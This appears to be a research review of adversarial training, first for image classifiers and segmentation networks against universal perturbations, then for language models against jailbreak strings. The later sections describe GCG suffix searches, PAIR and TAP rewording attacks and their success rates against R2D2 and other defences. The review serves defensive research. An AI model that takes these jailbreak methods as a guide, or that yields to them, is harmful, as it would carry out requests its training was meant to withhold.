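The reported perturbation sizes are probably too large, because the attack used to measure them seems weak. It needed a budget of 14.9 to cause 75% errors on an ordinary ResNet20, whereas Shafahi and colleagues had caused about 91% errors on an ordinary wide ResNet with a budget of 8. The networks differ, but a later test also suggests that the attack is weak. Sun and colleagues ran a targeted version of the attack on six undefended networks, and it succeeded on 49.7% of images on average, compared with 77.0% and 79.0% for two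 newer algorithms.

Individual values are also noisy. In one series of per-image training runs, training budgets of 18, 22 and 26 gave robustness values of 55.8, 93.3 and 63.8. The value of 93.3 more likely reflects a failed search than a sudden gain in robustness.

### CIFAR-10 results and the effect of sharing

Mummadi and colleagues trained networks with nine budgets and four values of σ for each group size. The table includes the best result at about 90% clean accuracy for each group size.

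| Training | Training budget | Clean accuracy | Size needed for 75% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 93.25% | 14.9 |
| Groups of 64 | 4 | 93.36% | 22.7 |
| Groups of 64 | 14 | 89.94% | 44.1 |
| Groups of 8 | 6 | 89.89% | 37.1 |
| Per-image | 4 | 89.70% | 38.1 |

With groups of 64 images, the required perturbation size rose by half with no loss of clean accuracy, and it nearly tripled with a loss of 3.3 points. A shared perturbation is a weaker attack than a per-image one of the same size, so the network can train with a much larger budget before its clean accuracy falls to 90% (14 instead of 4 in this case).

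Sharing accounts for the smaller part of the improvement. Per-image training raised the required size from 14.9 to 38.1, and sharing across groups of 64 added another six. Groups of 8 brought no visible benefit, even though their theoretical bound is at least as tight as the one for per-image training. They reached 37.1, but single values are so noisy that the difference from 38.1 means little.

### The comparison with earlier defences

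Mummadi and colleagues tested two earlier defences that used stored perturbations on the same ResNet20. They did not test the generator method of Hayes and Danezis or the universal adversarial training that Shafahi and colleagues were developing at the same time.

| Defence | Perturbations in training | Length | Average time per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-F recipe | Stored pool of ten, replaced each round | 5 rounds of 5 epochs | 3,118 s |
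| Fictitious play | Growing pool | 45 epochs | 3,840 s |
| Shared adversarial training | New for every batch | 65 epochs | 189 s |

Groups of 64 gave a better trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness than either earlier defence, under both the 200-step gradient attack and the 2016 algorithm.

All the networks were tested on new perturbations computed with the same settings. Using two attacks also made the comparison fairer, because the gradient attack resembles the one used in shared adversarial training, while the 2016 algorithm produced the perturbations in both pools. Groups of 64 did best under both attacks, so a match between the training attack and the test attack can't explain the result.

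Even with the same settings, an attack may work less well on one kind of trained network than on another. The defences also received unequal tuning. The comparison uses the best of 36 combinations of budget and σ for shared adversarial training with groups of 64, but Mummadi and colleagues describe only one configuration for each earlier defence and do not give the size of its stored perturbations. If those perturbations were small, a larger budget might have narrowed the gap. The gap is hard to state exactly because the paper shows the results for the earlier defences only as points on a graph.

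This is still the best available comparison between a stored pool and perturbations recomputed for every batch, and it favours recomputing. It also fits the overfitting explanation, although it can't separate the effect of fresh perturbations from that of having thousands more of them.

A later comparison on less data is more favourable to the pool. Sun and colleagues compared their stored pool of ten perturbations with per-image ones recomputed throughout fine-tuning. Both methods used the same small share of the training data. The figures are averages over six networks.

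| Fine-tuning | Change in clean accuracy | Targeted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Per-image, aimed at the attacker's class | −10.4 points | 16.7% |
| Per-image, untargeted | −16.8 points | 45.5% |
| Stored pool of ten, aimed at the attacker's class | 0.0 points | 22.3% |

The test may not have used fresh perturbations, in which case the results would overstate how well the pool works. But the loss of clean accuracy does not depend on the attack, and it suggests that recomputing per-image perturbations can be a poor choice when training data are scarce. The experiment did not include shared perturbations, which might have reduced accuracy less.

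### Cost relative to a stored pool

At the reported rates, the full 65-epoch run of shared adversarial training takes about 3.4 hours. A single five-epoch round with a stored pool takes 4.3 hours, and all five rounds take about 22 hours.

Once the pool's ten patterns exist, adding them to images takes almost no time, whereas four perturbation steps per batch make shared adversarial training several times slower than ordinary training. Nearly all of the pool's 3,118 seconds per epoch must therefore come from computing the patterns with the DeepFool-based 2016 algorithm. With an attack about 16 times faster, the two methods would take roughly the same time per epoch. Shafahi and colleagues measured a range of speedups for their gradient attack that includes this figure.

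The older algorithm is also slow on larger networks. Sun and colleagues needed more than 40 minutes to compute one universal perturbation with an open-source version of it, so computing a pool of ten would take nearly seven hours before any retraining.

### Results on 200 ImageNet classes

For larger images, Mummadi and colleagues used 200 ImageNet classes at the original resolution, with 258,601 training images and 10,000 validation images. They fine-tuned a wide ResNet for 30 epochs, with each perturbation either computed for a single image or shared by a group of 32. They did not run the stored pool or fictitious play on this dataset. All the fine-tuned networks below trained on perturbed images only.

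| Training | Training budget | Clean accuracy | Size needed for 75% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 77.57% | 8.4 |
| Groups of 32 | 2 | 77.41% | 14.9 |
| Groups of 32 | 6 | 75.22% | 19.7 |
| Per-image | 2 | 74.83% | 20.2 |
| Groups of 32 | 10 | 72.74% | 25.6 |
| Per-image | 4 | 71.84% | 23.9 |
| Groups of 32 | 14 | 70.04% | 28.9 |
| Per-image | 6 | 67.79% | 24.9 |

Training with groups of 32 tripled the required perturbation size but lowered clean accuracy by about five points. Its advantage over per-image training only becomes clear at around 70% accuracy, since the two are practically equal at about 75%.

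A universal perturbation made the ordinary network assign almost all images to the same wrong class, and earlier experiments had found such dominant classes too. The defended networks spread their wrong answers over many more classes. Jetley and colleagues had theorised that the directions in which a network is vulnerable are also the ones it uses to recognise images, and Mummadi and colleagues therefore recommend re-examining this theory on defended networks.

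### Street scenes

Universal perturbations are a practical concern for vehicles, because a semi-transparent sticker on a camera lens adds the same pattern to every picture. Mummadi and colleagues tested their method on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes in which the network must label every pixel as road, pedestrian, building and so on. They measured performance on unperturbed images by intersection over union, which is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap divided by the area they cover together, averaged over classes.

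The undefended network scored 49.3%. They chose a per-image version and a shared version of the training that each scored about 45%. The per-image version trained with a budget of 8, and the shared version trained with a budget of 30 and groups of five images. In the targeted tests, the attacker tried to make the network output a particular, unrelated street scene and succeeded if 95% of the pixels matched it. In the untargeted test, the attacker succeeded if 95% of the pixels were wrong.

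| Attack | Undefended | Per-image training | Shared training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal, targeted | 19.9 | 62.5 | 111.7 |
| Universal, untargeted | 8.5 | 25 | 47.8 |
| Per-image, targeted | about 3 | 11 | 5.9 |

The entries are the perturbation sizes needed for an attack to succeed. Compared with per-image training, shared training nearly doubled the size needed for universal attacks but roughly halved the size needed for per-image attacks. The universal figures are rough, since each search checked its perturbations on only 16 images. A perturbation of size 111.7 dominates the picture and contains visible shapes from the target scene.

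Mummadi and colleagues attribute the trade-off to what each attack can do to an image. A per-image perturbation can weaken existing structure, such as the edges of a windowsill, and add structure from the target scene. A universal perturbation can only add structure, because the attacker doesn't know where the edges in each image will be. Shared perturbations become more like universal ones as more images share them, and training on them mostly teaches the network to ignore added structure.

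### Patches and stronger searches

Metzen, one of the method's inventors, later worked with Finnie and Hutmacher to test shared adversarial training against patches. On TinyImageNet, a network trained with one shared patch per batch of 128 images had 58% clean accuracy but only 6% under the strongest of four attacks. Per-image training also reached 6%, so sharing brought no gain. The three researchers' own method, which keeps and revises 1,000 patches, reached 53%.

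They attribute the difference to the starting point of the search. Shared adversarial training begins each batch from a random pattern and takes only a few steps, which may not be enough to find a strong patch. In that case, the chain of upper bounds no longer applies. Their method instead starts from patches already improved over many batches. They admit that they did not tune the step size for shared training extensively, so it may be able to do better than 6%.

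The same experiments give a reason to doubt evaluations that use one attack setting. For each network, Metzen and colleagues tried seven step sizes and three momentum values (momentum carries part of the previous step into the next), with 2,500 steps per attack. When the attack started from random noise, very few of these settings greatly reduced the accuracy of the networks with per-image or shared training. The 2018 evaluation used a single schedule of 200 steps on CIFAR-10, so it could have missed weaknesses that appear under only a few settings.

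They also trained networks against faint perturbations over the whole image, with a budget of 20. They found no stable settings for shared training in this experiment but, based on the 2018 results, they expected it to do slightly better than per-image training.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under the strongest attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55% | 3% |
| Per-image | 48% | 21% |
| One running perturbation | 46% | 17% |
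| 1,000 revised perturbations | 48% | 39% |

Recomputing perturbations for the current weights thus helps, but starting from a large, varied collection helps considerably more. This supports part of the overfitting explanation. The problem with a stored pool may be that it is never updated, rather than that it stores perturbations.

### Bounds that come with a proof

*Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* uses a similar chain of upper bounds in a method called CITRUS. CITRUS restricts the attacker to perturbations that each fool at least k images, rather than enlarging a group of images. As k grows, fewer perturbations qualify, so the worst possible loss falls and the bound tightens. The bound holds as long as k is at most the number of images that the best universal perturbation fools.

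CITRUS uses k = 2 and approximates the restriction by training each image on small regions around perturbations computed for the other images in the batch. Including the image's own perturbation reduced clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 63.12% to 50.24% and raised provable accuracy only from 39.88% to 40.06%. This agrees with the 2018 finding that training on per-image perturbations lowers clean accuracy more than is necessary to defend against universal ones.

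The provable accuracy is a guaranteed minimum under any universal perturbation with a budget of 8, computed for five images at a time and averaged. Universal adversarial training had 94.28% clean accuracy but 0.87% provable accuracy, and the version with one perturbation per class had 94.91% and 1.51%. The networks' actual accuracy under attack may be higher, because the verification method can fail to prove robustness that exists. A perturbation that only has to work on five images is also much easier to find than one for a whole test set. The paper did not test shared adversarial training, so nobody has established how much of that method's measured robustness is provable.

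## Retraining language models on adversarial text strings

Language models have a counterpart to universal perturbations. An attacker can search for one string of text that, when added to many requests, makes a model give answers it was trained to withhold. R2D2, a defence from 2024, trains a model on adversarial strings and keeps revising the strings as the model changes. The resulting model resisted newly computed strings well, but it still complied with most harmful requests that another language model had reworded.

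### Universal strings and the missing budget

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes its answer one token at a time. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) measures how well chat models keep refusing under attack, using 400 harmful text requests. Its attack success rate is the share of requests that the model carries out or clearly tries to carry out. Unlike the fooling rate, this includes requests that the model would have carried out without an attack.

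Llama 2 7B Chat, a model with extensive safety training, carried out 0.8% of the requests when no adversarial string was added. Adding a string optimised for many requests at once raised this to 21.2%, and optimising a separate string for each request raised it to 32.5%. As with images, attacks optimised separately for each request should be at least as strong as shared ones.

One difference between text and images that matters for retraining is that text is discrete. A pixel value can change slightly, but a token can only be swapped for another token, so an attacker has to search among replacements instead of following the gradient in small steps. GCG, the search method that R2D2 uses, took 20 minutes to produce one test case for a model with 7 billion weights.

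Text has no agreed perturbation budget. Changing every pixel value by up to 10 leaves a photograph recognisable, but adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Mazeika and colleagues therefore treat attacks on chat models as unbounded, so any input that produces the harmful answer counts. In their view, adversarial training restricts what a chat model may output, whereas it makes an image network less sensitive to small changes.

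Researchers can still limit how many tokens an attacker adds and where, but this does not guarantee that the meaning stays the same. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) studied mainly text classifiers. Two of their tasks are designed so that the added text cannot change the correct label, and for the others they checked a random sample by hand.

### How R2D2 renews its pool

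Before R2D2, Jain and colleagues (2023) tried the closest text counterpart to the VGG-F recipe. They fine-tuned a model on a fixed set of harmful prompts, without optimising the prompts against it during fine-tuning. Mazeika and colleagues describe the results as negative. They wanted to update the strings as the model changed, but computing new ones for every batch would have taken too long.

R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense) instead keeps a pool of 180 test cases. Each consists of an attack text and a target, which is the opening of the harmful answer that the text should produce. Every text is optimised for its own target, so the pool contains strings made for single requests and no universal strings. Training repeats these steps:

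1. Draw eight test cases at random from the pool.
2. Improve their texts with five search steps against the current model.
3. Update the model's weights to make the target answers less likely and a fixed refusal more likely, while also training on ordinary conversations to keep the model useful.
4. After every 50 updates, reset a random 20% of the pool to keep it varied.

Step 3 adds up three losses. The first two are −log(1 − p) and −log r, where p is the probability that the model gives to the target answer and r is the probability that it gives to the refusal. The first loss is 2.3 when p is 90% and 0.01 when p is 1%. Further training on a test case that no longer works therefore helps the model little, unless the search in step 2 makes the test case work again.

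Mazeika and colleagues ran 500 updates on Mistral 7B, a 2023 model not yet tuned for conversation. The updates involved 4,000 test-case revisions, or about 22 for each place in the pool. Counting the resets, training used roughly 500 different test cases. It took 16 hours on eight graphics cards. Computing 4,000 test cases from scratch, at 20 minutes each, would have taken the same cards about a week.

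Like the patches that Metzen and colleagues later revised during image training, the pooled texts keep improving against the current weights.

### New strings and reworded requests

Mazeika and colleagues compared the trained model with Zephyr 7B, which other developers had fine-tuned from the same Mistral model. The table gives attack success rates on all 400 requests.

| Attack | Zephyr 7B | Model trained with R2D2 |
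|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | about 66% | 14.2% |
| New string for each request | 69.5% | 5.5% |
| New string shared across requests | 62.5% | 4.9% |
| Shared strings made on other models | 61.1% | 0.0% |
| Jailbreak templates written by people | 66.0% | 13.6% |
| Rewording by a language model (PAIR) | 58.8% | 48.0% |
| Rewording with a branching search (TAP) | 66.5% | 60.8% |

For the second and third rows, the attacker optimised new strings against the trained model. R2D2 did well on both, so training on strings for single requests evidently also protected the model against shared strings. The 0.0% is less informative because those strings came from Llama 2 and Vicuna models and did not exploit the trained model's own weaknesses.

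Zephyr is a poor baseline for measuring what the strings contributed. Its developers did not train it to avoid harmful answers, so it carried out about two thirds of the harmful requests without any attack. New strings for each request raised that rate by only about four percentage points, and shared strings did not raise it at all. Much of the fall from 69.5% to 5.5% must therefore come from learning to refuse harmful requests in general. A control model trained to refuse the same requests without the strings would show how much the strings added.

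The trained model also refused more often with an adversarial string than without one. The difference was largest on the 100 requests that come with supporting text, such as a description of a person to deceive. The model carried out 48% of these without a string, but 21% with a string made for the request and 18.3% with a shared string. It may have learned to treat unnatural text as a reason to refuse. An attacker can choose to leave the string out, so the attack success rate on the full set is at least 14.2%, not 5.5%.

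GCG could not reach a low loss on the trained model even with more steps. This could mean that few successful strings remain, or that the search has become less effective at finding them. Three other string searches had success rates between 0.2% and 5.5%, which is some evidence that few remain, although all three look for the same kind of text.

PAIR and TAP instead use a second language model to rewrite the request repeatedly in ordinary language until the target model answers it. Against the R2D2 model, TAP raised the success rate from 14.2% to 60.8%, almost as high as on Zephyr. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that the gains are smaller for attacks unlike the one used in training, and suggest that training may need to include several kinds of attack. The average success rate they report over all attacks fell from 62.7% to 19.1%, but this average makes the weakness hard to see because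 nearly half of those attacks search for strings.

It is uncertain how much R2D2 lowers ordinary performance. On MT-Bench, a test of general knowledge and conversation scored out of 10, the R2D2 model got 6.0, compared with 6.5 for Mistral 7B Instruct and 7.34 for Zephyr. Mazeika and colleagues prefer the comparison with Mistral because Zephyr's training included an extra stage that they left out. Neither Mistral nor Zephyr had the same fine-tuning as the R2D2 model minus the adversarial part, so neither gap isolates the effect of R2D2.

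### Repeated rounds with a growing pool

Howe and colleagues provide the closest evidence on repeated rounds of retraining in language models. They trained Pythia models (7.6 million to 11.6 billion weights) and Qwen2.5 models (0.5 to 7 billion) on classification tasks such as detecting spam and judging film reviews. The attacker could add ten tokens to the end of a text. Attack success here is the share of texts classified correctly before the attack that the model gets wrong after it.

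In each round, they attacked 200 training texts using the current model and added the results to a pool. They then trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from this pool and from clean data. They never removed texts from the pool, so by the fifth round it held 1,000 attacked texts. This method resembles fictitious play, but each attacked text has its own string instead of a universal perturbation.

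On several tasks, attack success fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds. Further rounds brought it below 5% for models of all sizes, and accuracy on clean text usually stayed the same or improved. The VGG-F experiment, by contrast, gained nothing after its first round. Keeping the strings from earlier rounds may explain the difference, but Howe and colleagues did not test discarding them. They also used many more attacks per round, and attacks limited to ten added tokens may be easier to defend against than attacks that can change every pixel.

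Models trained on GCG strings also resisted a stronger version of GCG, as well as BEAST, a different search that adds 25 tokens. The string's position mattered more than the choice of attack. When the attacker inserted the string 90% of the way through the text, large models kept most of their robustness, but small ones improved slowly or stopped improving. No model reliably resisted a string placed at the beginning.

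Doubling both sides' computation also favoured the attacker, raising attack success for a fixed model size. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, though each round took more computation. Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders could eventually gain the advantage if models keep growing, but this extrapolates beyond the sizes they tested.

String length may be less of an obstacle than position. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Fu and colleagues (2025) found theoretical and practical evidence that training on strings of one length protects against quadratically longer ones, so doubling the training length would roughly quadruple the length the model can withstand.

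### Training on internal perturbations

Later defences mostly avoid the slow search for adversarial text. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which its layers then transform. Unlike tokens, these numbers can change gradually, so a defender can perturb them with a few gradient steps, as in image training. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) describes this approach as orders of magnitude more efficient than training on optimised text, and reports that it also considerably improves robustness to real strings.

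He, Lin and colleagues compared it with a pool of strings in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026). They trained film review classifiers and attacked each finished model with new GCG strings. They call their pool method R2D2, but it follows Howe and colleagues.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Pythia-1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 97% | 99% | 97% |
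| Pool of strings | 58% | 35% | 19% |
| Perturbed embeddings | 8% | 35% | 19% |
| Perturbed inner layers | 2% | 10% | 14% |

The entries are attack success rates. Perturbing the inner layers, with new perturbations computed at every training step, worked best on all three models. The pool also took 5 to 22 times as much compute per training step, but it did much worse only on Llama and, compared with inner-layer training, on Qwen. He and colleagues say that more rounds might improve the pool's results, so the 58% may reflect too little training. Howe and colleagues had reached much lower rates with longer training, though on other models and tasks.

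Another of their experiments shows how closely the training perturbations must match the model. To save computation, He and colleagues computed the perturbations on a reduced copy of Pythia and used them to train a small add-on to the full model. Attacks succeeded 26% of the time when the copy was not reduced, and 33% when it lacked the 25% of internal units that mattered least for the attack. When a random 25% was removed instead, attacks succeeded 95% of the time, about the same as with no defence, even though the copy was freshly made. The mismatch may be smaller for a stored pool, because a few epochs of fine-tuning may change a model less than removing a quarter of its units.

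Results for the same method show that testing with only one attack can understate a model's vulnerability. On Qwen, GCG succeeded on 26% of texts, while repeatedly trying random strings succeeded on 38%. He and colleagues suspect that the random strings exploited a tendency to switch from negative to positive reviews, which GCG did not fully expose.

Some defences combine internal perturbations with attacks on the text. *MixAT* (2025) adds them to requests that have been reworded to sound more persuasive. The resulting chat models resisted most reworded attacks almost perfectly but remained slightly more vulnerable to GCG. Making GCG strings 10% of the training mix improved resistance to GCG without much change in usefulness or in resistance to other attacks. However, training took five times as long, even though the GCG search ran for only 100 steps in training, compared with 500 in the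 test.

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) observes that many text defences target a single attack and that researchers rarely test whether these defences transfer to other attacks. None of the experiments described here directly reproduces the VGG-F experiment on text, which would involve training a model on a fixed pool of universal strings, computing a new universal string for the retrained model, and repeating the cycle. Howe and colleagues ran repeated rounds but used a separate string for every text. Mazeika and colleagues tested new shared strings, but after a single training run.
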